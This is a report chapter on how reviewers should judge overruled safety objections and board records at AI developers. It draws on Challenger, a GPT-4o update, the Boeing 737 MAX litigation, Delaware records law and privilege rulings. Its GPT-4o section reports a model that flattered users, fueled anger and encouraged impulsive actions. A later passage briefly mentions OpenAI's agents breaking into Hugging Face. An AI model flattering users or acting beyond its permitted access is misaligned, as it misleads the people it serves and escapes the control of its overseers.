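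The judge also warned one of the trial groups about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The warning had no measurable effect. In that group, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% in the other.

The students decided alone, unlike a jury, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. The experiment also cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, so the planning group may have been too relaxed. A reviewer should therefore assume only that a developer's staff saw the risk differently before a launch, not that they saw it accurately.

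Trying hard to be fair is unlikely to remove the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski report that the methods that reduced it in earlier experiments required people to give reasons why events might have turned out differently. A reviewer could write out such reasons before judging an objection, or give the file to a colleague who does not know how the launch went.

Ignoring the outcome completely would be a mistake too. *Hindsight Evidence*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, criticizes courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence about the quality of a decision. Bad decisions presumably lead to harm more often than good ones, so harm is a reason to suspect the decision was bad. But the harm is separate from the objection, and a reviewer should not count it twice by also treating the objection as wiser than it looked at the time.

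### A worked example

Suppose 10% of a developer's deployment decisions are unsound, meaning unreasonable given what the company knew or could easily have found out. Suppose also that staff object to 60% of the unsound decisions and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, staff would object to 60 of the 100 unsound ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones. An objection therefore raises the chance that a decision was unsound from 10% to about 18% (60 out of 330).

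Some overruled objections make a specific claim that nobody answers. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are unsound, and these objections occur on 30% of the unsound decisions and 3% of the sound ones, they occur on 30 unsound decisions and 27 sound ones. A decision that drew such an objection then has about a 53% chance (30 out of 57) of being unsound.

| What the file contains | Unsound decisions | Sound decisions | Chance the decision was unsound |
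|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| A specific, unanswered objection | 30 | 27 | 53% |
| Only a vague or answered objection | 30 | 243 | 11% |
| No objection | 40 | 630 | 6% |

Most of the information comes from the specific, unanswered objections. A vague or answered one moves the figure only from 10% to 11%.

The results depend heavily on these rates, which are all invented. If only 2% of decisions were unsound, a specific, unanswered objection would raise the chance that a decision was unsound to 17%, not 53%. To measure the real rates, a researcher would need a developer's complete list of deployment decisions, including those that turned out well, with every objection and answer. People who knew neither the outcomes nor the objections would have to judge which decisions were sound. The drug files are closer to this than anything AI developers have published, but they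 cover only approved drugs, and MacGregor and colleagues did not study whether disputed drugs later proved less safe.

The same method can factor in an accident. If 20% of unsound decisions and 5% of sound ones lead to serious harm, then harm alone raises the chance that a decision was unsound from 10% to 31%. Harm and an ordinary objection together raise it to 47%, provided that the two are otherwise unrelated, so the decision would still be slightly more likely sound than unsound.

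Weak evidence can justify a cheap test. Suppose a delay for testing would cost Larkfield $300,000 and would prevent a $2 million loss if the decision to release was unsound. If there is a 10% chance that the decision was unsound, the delay saves $200,000 on average, which is less than it costs. At 18%, it saves $360,000 on average and is worth it. So managers can be wrong to dismiss an objection even if it gives a later reviewer little reason to condemn the release.

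### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket motors, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 29°F. The rubber O-rings that sealed the motors' joints had never flown below 53°F, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. Managers at NASA's Marshall center, which oversaw the motors, disputed this reasoning. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour, then its executives returned and recommended launching. One of the joints failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

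The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the objection never reached the senior officials who approved the launch. It thought they would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the Challenger accident to "mistake, not misconduct" (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004). She started from the familiar account, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overruled their engineers, but abandoned it after years in the archives. Engineers and managers had together accepted damage to the O-rings on flight after flight, until it seemed normal. Several supposed rule violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. For instance, when managers "waived" a launch constraint, they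 signed a document recording an extra review, but the commission took the word to mean that they had ignored the constraint.

Vaughan also argues that hindsight shaped the commission's evidence. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. It also quoted a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the joint's design "unacceptable". Ray had written that making no change was unacceptable, had listed possible changes, and later helped carry them out. But *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports that in 1979 Ray and a colleague did call the design "completely unacceptable". A single memo can make an objection look stronger or weaker than it was, so a reviewer needs to read the whole series.

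Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, did not accept Vaughan's account and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." The NASA history adds that Thiokol was about to lose its monopoly on the motors, which gave its executives a reason to please NASA. The dispute over motives may never be settled, but a reviewer can still judge the decision. People acting in good faith can make unsound decisions, and Vaughan describes a gradual "descent into poor judgment".

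In its objection, Thiokol specified a part, how that part could fail and a minimum temperature. Marshall's managers answered the objection, which put it somewhere between the strong and weak objections in the worked example. They pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and argued that a backup ring would hold if the main one was slow to seal. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when they asked him to.

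The answer was poor, though, because the argument had narrowed to two flights, one cold and one warm. According to the NASA history, all four flights below 63°F had O-ring problems in these joints, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems was about 1 in 300. Nobody made this comparison that night. It looks obvious now partly because everyone knows temperature was the right thing to examine, but the flight records already existed and the calculation takes minutes.

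Marshall's managers also reversed the usual burden of proof. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that his side had tried to prove the motor would fail and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". An objector's lack of proof is not evidence of safety, so a reviewer should give little weight to a reply to the objection that relies on it.

Another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA on the morning of the same launch that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and NASA went ahead. The Presidential Commission thought Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and the decision to launch in such ice questionable, but found that the ice did not cause the accident. Thiokol's warning about the O-rings is the famous one because the accident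 bore it out, but the accident did not show whether Rockwell's warning was sound.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, results from the company's standard tests and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

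OpenAI says that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that the testers did not explicitly raise it and the release process did not test for it. If so, the objection was vague and would belong in the table's third row, where it barely changes the odds.

Press accounts make the objection sound stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (reprinted in Khaleej Times), reports that trial users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily, while the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, adds that the team warned against the release and found the model too "sycophantic".

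If the team did use that word, the objection was specific and the trial did not address it. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well in a trial that measured what users liked. The team's original message would show which account is right. Both accounts date from after the withdrawal, when employees might remember the team's doubts as more precise than they were, and the company had an interest in remembering them as vaguer.

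A reviewer would also want the testers' notes on other releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The testers' remark that the April update felt off would mean little if they had said the same about every update, but would deserve more attention if they had said it only once.

OpenAI promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when user trials look good. Applying that policy to every vague doubt would stop many sound releases. In the worked example, it would block 243 sound decisions to catch 30 unsound ones. A less disruptive response would be to ask the testers for examples of what bothered them and build a quick test from those. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process only after the withdrawal.

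### Questions to ask about an objection

The minimum dissent record should contain some of what a reviewer needs to judge an objection. The reviewer will have to get the rest by reading other files and talking to people.

- What did the objector expect to go wrong? Thiokol's engineers described a failure that others could look for in the flight records, whereas "felt off" gave OpenAI's managers little to check.
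- How did the objector know? Boisjoly had personally inspected O-rings from earlier flights, which should count for more than a general unease about the cold.
- How often does this person object? Boisjoly had accepted earlier flights despite the damage, so his opposition to this one carried more information than it would have from someone who opposed every launch.
- Did the answer address the claim? Replying that users like the model, or that the objector cannot prove the danger, leaves the claim standing.
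- Who disagreed with the objector, and why? A reviewer who interviews only the objectors will hear a more one-sided debate than the managers did.
- If harm followed, did it happen in the way the objector predicted? An accident with a different cause does not show that the objector was right.
- What would it have cost to find out? Larkfield could have settled most of its engineer's objection with a rerun that took little more than a week.

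## What board minutes and their silences prove: the Boeing 737 MAX case

A board's minutes may record no objections and never mention safety. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have had to decide what such omissions prove. In 2021, one of these courts let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, largely because of what was missing from the board's papers.

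### The duty of oversight

Delaware law expects directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company, even though they do not run it day to day. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over charges that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for failing to set up any reasonable way of learning what was going on. He also called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

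The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and defined two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any system for bringing risks to their attention, or they can set one up and consciously ignore its reports. Either breach requires bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank in that case had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court still threw out the claim because the bank had a reporting system, and the system's failure did not prove bad faith by the directors.

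Most claims fail because bad faith is hard to show, and procedure adds another obstacle. The legal claim belongs to the company, so shareholders suing on its behalf must usually show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. One way is to give specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Shareholders must do this before they can question witnesses or demand evidence in the lawsuit, so they depend on whatever board papers they can get beforehand.

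Board papers helped a shareholder revive such a claim in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) wrote for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court that the suit could go ahead. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Inspectors had found problems at the plants, but the minutes recorded no board discussion of them.

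Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. But the managers chose whether those briefings covered food safety. The court held that leaving this to their discretion was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical" to the business. Following the regulations did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety.

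### What Boeing's papers contained

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor had pushed the plane's nose down.

Boeing's shareholders then used Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Boeing produced more than 44,000 documents, about 630,000 pages in all. The shareholders based their complaint on these documents, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on them in her decision in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

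No board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee oversaw risk, but mainly financial risk. The full board did not set aside regular time for safety, and management had no standing instruction to report on it. When managers mentioned safety, they chose what to pass on, and most of it was favorable. Employees' safety complaints reached managers but not the directors.

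The shareholders also used the papers to reconstruct what the board did between the crashes. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. They held an optional call about it on November 23 and first discussed it at a formal meeting in mid-December, which was already scheduled. In February 2019 they considered an internal investigation but postponed it while regulators carried out their own. Less than four weeks after the second crash, the board created a committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its airplanes.

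Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety before the first crash, and that it then treated the crash mostly as a publicity and litigation problem instead of a warning.

### What the court inferred from silence

Boeing's lawyers could point to scattered mentions of safety in the board's papers, but not to regular discussion. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that evidence helpful to Boeing did not exist if it was missing from such a large document production. No committee had safety in its charter, and the subject was not a regular agenda item. Neither fact could be explained by a secretary forgetting to write down a conversation about safety.

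David Calhoun, the board's lead director, had told journalists that the directors met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the plane. The company's records contradicted this. Zurn reasoned that the false account supported an inference that the directors knew what they should have been doing. This inference mattered because silence alone did not establish bad faith. When an AI developer publicly describes how carefully its board examined a model, a reviewer can likewise compare that description with the company's records.

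The ruling decided only that the case could proceed. At that stage, a Delaware court accepts the shareholders' specific factual claims as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. The directors had not yet testified, and some might have described long conversations about safety that nobody wrote down. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

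The court approved the $237.5 million settlement on February 23, 2022, as Montgomery (2022) reported in *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal*. Under the agreement, quoted in ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*, the directors' insurers paid Boeing on their behalf. Montgomery put the cost of the crashes to the company at about $22.5 billion, so Boeing recovered roughly 1% of its loss.

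Boeing also agreed to changes that addressed the gaps in its records. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the law firms that represented the shareholders, at least three directors must have expertise in relevant areas such as aviation or product safety, and Boeing's chief safety officer must report to the board's safety committee. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* adds that the company had to give employees a way to raise concerns. The settlement does not prove the allegations, because defendants also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

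### How silent minutes can mislead

Minutes are a poor record of conversation. Company lawyers often draft or edit them, and many boards deliberately keep them short. Short minutes may list the subjects and votes but leave out every question a director asked.

Suppose the board of Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, met six times in the year before its launch, and none of the minutes mention model safety. A director insists that the board discussed it every time. If the secretary records 80% of the subjects discussed, and each omission is an independent accident, the chance of leaving out safety all six times is about 1 in 16,000. But if a lawyer had told the secretary never to record discussions of safety, all six sets of minutes would omit it however much the directors had talked about it, so six omissions would be no stronger evidence than one.

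A reviewer can tell these explanations apart by checking how the same minutes treat other sensitive subjects. If the minutes describe a lawsuit and a data breach in detail, a habit of brevity does not explain why they omit safety. The reviewer should also ask whether Larkfield withheld any passages as legal advice or deleted any related messages.

When the record has a gap, agendas and slides can also support the opposite inference, that a board did discuss a matter. *Another Minute About Minutes* (Renck, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling in a case in which Odfjell Terminals board members gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a certain matter. The judge found that they probably had, because it was on the agenda, the slides covered it, and the board was unlikely to have skipped a whole section in a two-day meeting. That judge was ruling after a trial and had to decide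 what most likely happened, whereas in Boeing's case Zurn had to decide only what the shareholders could reasonably allege.

Boards can also learn to write protective minutes, which record enough about safety to defend the directors later. Soon after the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal reminded directors to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to shareholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Renck advises boards to treat the agenda, slides and minutes as possible evidence, and to give important subjects more space in the minutes than trivial ones.

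This is sensible advice, and a board that has to record a discussion of safety may be more likely to have one. But it also makes favorable minutes weaker evidence, because directors now know what courts look for. A line such as "the board discussed model safety for twenty minutes" is easy to write. Minutes are more convincing if they record a question that management could not answer, a request for a further test and the result of that test at the next meeting. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested are better evidence of oversight than agenda items, if the requests and the company's replies exist in writing.

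### What shareholders can demand since 2025

Delaware courts had gradually given shareholders access to more than formal board papers. Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) explains that shareholders could get emails if the formal papers were not enough for their purpose. A company that did business by email or kept poor minutes therefore risked having to hand over its directors' emails.

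The state legislature narrowed this right in March 2025. The amended Section 220, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "books and records" as a fixed list that includes minutes of the board and its committees, and materials given to them "in connection with actions taken". To get anything else, such as emails, a shareholder normally has to show a "compelling need" for those particular records. The shareholder must also show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require, that the records are essential to the investigation.

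Shareholders can obtain informal records more easily if the company has no minutes. The court can then order the company to produce the "functional equivalent" of minutes, such as an email summarizing a decision, as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. A company with no minutes may therefore have to hand over informal records that a company with brief, uninformative minutes can withhold. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) says that companies with thorough and consistent board documents can take advantage of the new protections, but the statute does not require minutes to be thorough.

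The first ruling under the new text, *Moran v. Unation* (December 2025), favored the shareholder. The court ordered the company to produce nearly all the records requested, including some outside the fixed list. But this was a default judgment, in which the court accepted the shareholder's well-pleaded facts, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would go. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21's amended books and records* emphasizes the additional hurdles shareholders now face.

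Dayforce, a payroll software company, did contest such a demand in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, a court magistrate's report dated August 6 (Mitchell, 2026). The company had agreed to a $12.3 billion takeover and told shareholders that none of its executives had discussed jobs with the buyer before signing. The day after the deal became public, its chief executive, David Ossip, posted "This will continue to be fun!!" and news articles quoted him as saying, "I'm going nowhere." Dayforce gave the shareholders 54 documents. The board had held private sessions without separate minutes, and its account of the negotiations differed in places from the existing minutes.

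Mitchell found that these gaps and inconsistencies justified an investigation. The standard is low, requiring only some evidence of possible wrongdoing. But Mitchell refused the shareholders' request for informal messages about Ossip's future job because they had not shown that the messages were the only meaningful source of the information, or that the formal record was too deficient to use. Shareholders can therefore still use gaps in minutes to justify an inspection, but they can no longer readily obtain the messages that might explain those gaps.

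Narrower access also makes it harder to infer that a discussion absent from the records never happened. Boeing had handed over so much that any evidence not in its records probably did not exist. If a company produces only 54 formal documents, the discussion could easily be in emails that the shareholders never saw. A court might still draw the inference, especially if the company could have volunteered the emails and did not, but an outside reviewer should be more cautious.

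In March 2026, in a case involving Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court also made it easier for shareholders to demand company records. They can now support a demand with sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, with evidence that emerged after they made it. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) notes that the judges were divided. The change on hearsay matters for AI developers because much of what the public knows about their internal disputes comes from journalists quoting unnamed employees.

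The same court had upheld other parts of the 2025 law in February, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Those parts protect certain deals in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and do not affect claims that directors ignored safety.

### Whether model safety is mission-critical

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether these directors' oversight duty covers the safety of AI models. The GPT-4o lawsuits in an earlier section concern harm to users, and the Musk v. Altman trial concerned OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, not whether shareholders can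 hold directors liable for failing to monitor a model's risks.

A court would have good reason to call model safety mission-critical. Models are these companies' main products, as ice cream was Blue Bell's, and the developers themselves warn that a dangerous one could cause a catastrophe. Their boards also have to oversee compliance with state law. California requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and Illinois has added yearly audits. But Delaware courts have been much less willing to blame directors for business risks that turned out badly. In *Citigroup* (2009), for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, because deciding which risks to take is part of a board's job.

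A developer could argue that releasing a model is a business judgment of this kind. That defense would be strongest if the board had considered and accepted the danger, and weakest if the developer had broken a safety law or nobody had told the board about the danger.

Even if safety is mission-critical, shareholders would struggle to show that OpenAI or Anthropic has no system for monitoring it. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic, under its own policy, sends its Risk Reports to the board. Shareholders would more likely have to prove that directors received a warning and consciously ignored it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could count as a warning about later incidents, as the Lion Air crash did at Boeing, but OpenAI's later pauses in training would be evidence that the company responded. An engineer's overruled objection would be weak evidence against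 directors who never saw it. It might matter more in a claim against an executive, since the Court of Chancery ruled in a 2023 McDonald's case that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

### Who could sue, and what they would get

Only a shareholder can bring this kind of claim or make a Section 220 demand. Users, safety groups and members of the public cannot, even if a model harms them. Employees may qualify if they own shares, but not if they hold only options, and someone who invests through a fund that owns the shares may not qualify. Private companies also sometimes ask employees and investors to waive their inspection rights. A suit claiming that a public benefit corporation struck the wrong balance between profit and its public purpose generally requires at least 2% of the shares, which is a huge holding in a leading AI developer. An oversight claim has no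 such minimum, though a company might argue that a safety complaint is really about that balance and so must meet it.

The company must also have suffered a loss, because any damages go to it. Boeing lost billions. If an AI model harmed outsiders but cost its developer little, shareholders would have little to recover.

A shareholder would find it hard to get most of the records that earlier sections recommend requesting. Larkfield's deployment committee consists of staff, so its minutes are not board committee minutes. The threshold determination, the engineer's objection and the head of safety's reply are also outside the fixed list, unless somebody gave them to the board for a decision.

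Anthropic's board receives the internal feedback on each Risk Report but does not normally have to approve the report, so the company could argue that the feedback was not provided in connection with any board action. That argument would be much weaker where the policy requires the board's approval, as it does for changes to the policy itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Section 220 covers a company's own records and some records of its subsidiaries, so investors in the company might be unable to demand the committee's minutes from the foundation.

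Directors have a much stronger right under the same statute. They may examine a company's books and other records for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and a company that objects must prove the purpose is improper. A Larkfield director who heard about the engineer's objection could ask to see it the same day, without showing a compelling need.

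## When lawyers' involvement keeps a safety record secret

A company that must hand over its records can usually withhold the legal advice in them. Lawyers take part in many deployment decisions, so an AI developer may have grounds to withhold some of the deliberation record. How much depends on what the lawyers were doing.

### Communications and facts

Attorney-client privilege lets a client, including a company, withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the drug maker Upjohn suspected that a subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win business, and Upjohn's general counsel sent questionnaires to managers around the world. When the tax authorities demanded the answers, the U.S. Supreme Court let Upjohn withhold them because the lawyer needed the information to advise the company.

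The privilege covers what employees tell the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The tax authorities could still question the same managers about the payments. Suppose the engineer at Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, had emailed the company's lawyer to ask whether the eight-hour test limit was legal. Larkfield could withhold the email in a lawsuit, but it would have to produce the test logs, and the engineer could testify about the three unfinished attempts.

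A privileged document stays privileged even if it is full of facts, so the other side has to get those facts elsewhere. People sometimes misread *Upjohn* as giving them access to any document that contains facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who cited the case to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

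A separate rule, work-product protection, covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It can cover a consultant's report as well as a lawyer's notes. It is easier to overcome, because an opponent can get the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. Courts protect the lawyers' own opinions much more strongly.

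### Legal advice mixed with business advice

Company lawyers often give business advice as well as legal advice, and one message may contain both. eDiscovery Law's *Privilege or Work Product Protections* notes that federal appeals courts disagree about how to decide whether such a message is privileged. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. The D.C. Circuit has asked only whether it was one of the significant purposes. A memo written mainly to decide whether a model is safe, and partly to assess the risk of lawsuits, might therefore be privileged in Washington, D.C., but not in California. The Supreme Court took up the question but dismissed the case in January 2023 without answering it.

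In August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied the Ninth Circuit's test to research at Meta. Four states wanted a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), the judge regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege does not protect. She refused to block the testimony as a whole and said she would rule on each communication separately. She also doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

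A California state court had taken a different view in January. It held that a lawyer's advice on what direction research should take, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an opponent might be able to obtain a lawyer's comments on a safety evaluation in federal court but not in state court.

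### The Capital One report

Companies sometimes run an investigation through a law firm in the hope of keeping its findings secret. Capital One tried this after a hacker obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to such incidents. In July 2019, days after the bank learned of the breach, its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work on the same terms, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers.

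In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a magistrate judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who had sued. Everyone accepted that the bank expected lawsuits when it commissioned the report. But work-product protection also required that the bank would not have obtained a similar report without that expectation, and it plainly would have, since it needed to know how the hacker got in. It had paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses and shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A district judge upheld the order.

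The retailer Target had kept its protection in a similar case in 2015 by running two investigations. One team did the ordinary work of finding out what had happened, and another helped the lawyers prepare for litigation. Target could withhold much of the second team's work, but the other side could still get the first team's findings.

An AI developer that investigates a dangerous failure is in much the same position, because it has to find the cause before it can safely keep the model in use, whether or not anybody sues. If Larkfield's usual testers wrote the report on their usual terms, sending it to a law firm first would probably not protect it.

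### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege does not protect communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the consumer protection case *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams applied this exception on October 23, 2025, to four documents about Meta's research on teenagers.

The documents contained messages that Meta researchers sent each other between November 2022 and July 2023 about the company's lawyers' advice. By then, families and others were already suing Meta in a related federal case. Two discussed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerabilities, because government investigators could use those passages. Another discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign a study, and the last was about a presentation on harmful content. Meta had handed the documents over and then demanded them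 back, claiming they were privileged.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice in order to obscure its liability. In her view, the exception also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system," even if it is not a crime or fraud. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

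Two California courts then considered the same four documents and upheld the privilege. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains the federal ruling. The magistrate judge agreed that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, would lose the privilege. But Meta had kept earlier versions of the study documents and slides, so nothing had been lost. The judge ordered Meta to produce those versions and warned that his ruling would no longer hold if they did not exist.

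Williams refused to reconsider the D.C. order in January 2026, and the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene in July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the appeals court said it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion. That test is much harder to meet than the one in an ordinary appeal, so the decision does not establish that she was right.

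Business groups think Williams went too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that almost any advice about avoiding liability makes a company harder to sue, so "obfuscation" could cover routine legal work. Lawyers often review drafts for careless wording, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion. The groups also object that Williams refused to consider sworn employee statements that the federal court in California had accepted.

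The objection has some force. A Larkfield lawyer would improve a report by asking a tester to replace "this model is dangerous" with "three attempts were still making progress at eight hours," but would make it misleading by asking the tester to delete the three attempts. A reviewer with both versions of the report could tell these edits apart without reading the lawyer's message. The reviewer would not learn who wanted the change or why, but would see the deleted safety information.

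Timing also limits the exception. In a copyright case against Meta, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson (2025) refused to apply it to a document created after the alleged crime was over. A lawyer's memo, written afterward, on how to defend a reckless release would therefore usually stay privileged, even if the release was illegal.

### OpenAI's deleted training data

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the online collection Library Genesis. OpenAI used them to make two datasets for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Authors later sued for copyright infringement and wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets.

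A discussion is not privileged just because it includes a lawyer. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce Slack messages in which ten people, including company lawyers, had discussed the deletion. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes her finding that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice." The lawyers' only contribution had been to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear."

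In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use." OpenAI later withdrew that statement and claimed that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived the privilege, partly because it had disclosed a reason and partly because it denied infringing copyright willfully.

On February 6, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein reversed that ruling in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He found that OpenAI did not waive the privilege by saying that nobody was using the datasets, because that statement revealed no legal advice. Denying willful infringement did not waive it either, because the authors had to prove willfulness and OpenAI had promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was legal. Both judges rejected the authors' argument that the crime-fraud exception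 applied. Stein set aside only the November order, not the October one about Slack.

A developer that argues in court that it relied on its lawyers' approval will generally have to disclose their advice, but one that only denies being reckless will not. A company can also publicly praise its safety process in general terms without waiving privilege over what its lawyers said about it. A Meta executive had publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked, and Williams held that the denial did not waive privilege because it disclosed no specific legal advice.

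### What the Musk trial revealed

Litigation has revealed some of OpenAI's deployment decisions, mostly through testimony given years later. In spring 2026, several witnesses at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI discussed whether the company had followed its own safety procedures.

Mira Murati testified that Altman had misreported a legal decision about a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it did not need one. An expert on nonprofits, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, assumed the allegation was true and testified that a board should not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe.

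Testimony also covered GPT-4, which was in use in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," Piedmont Exedra reported.

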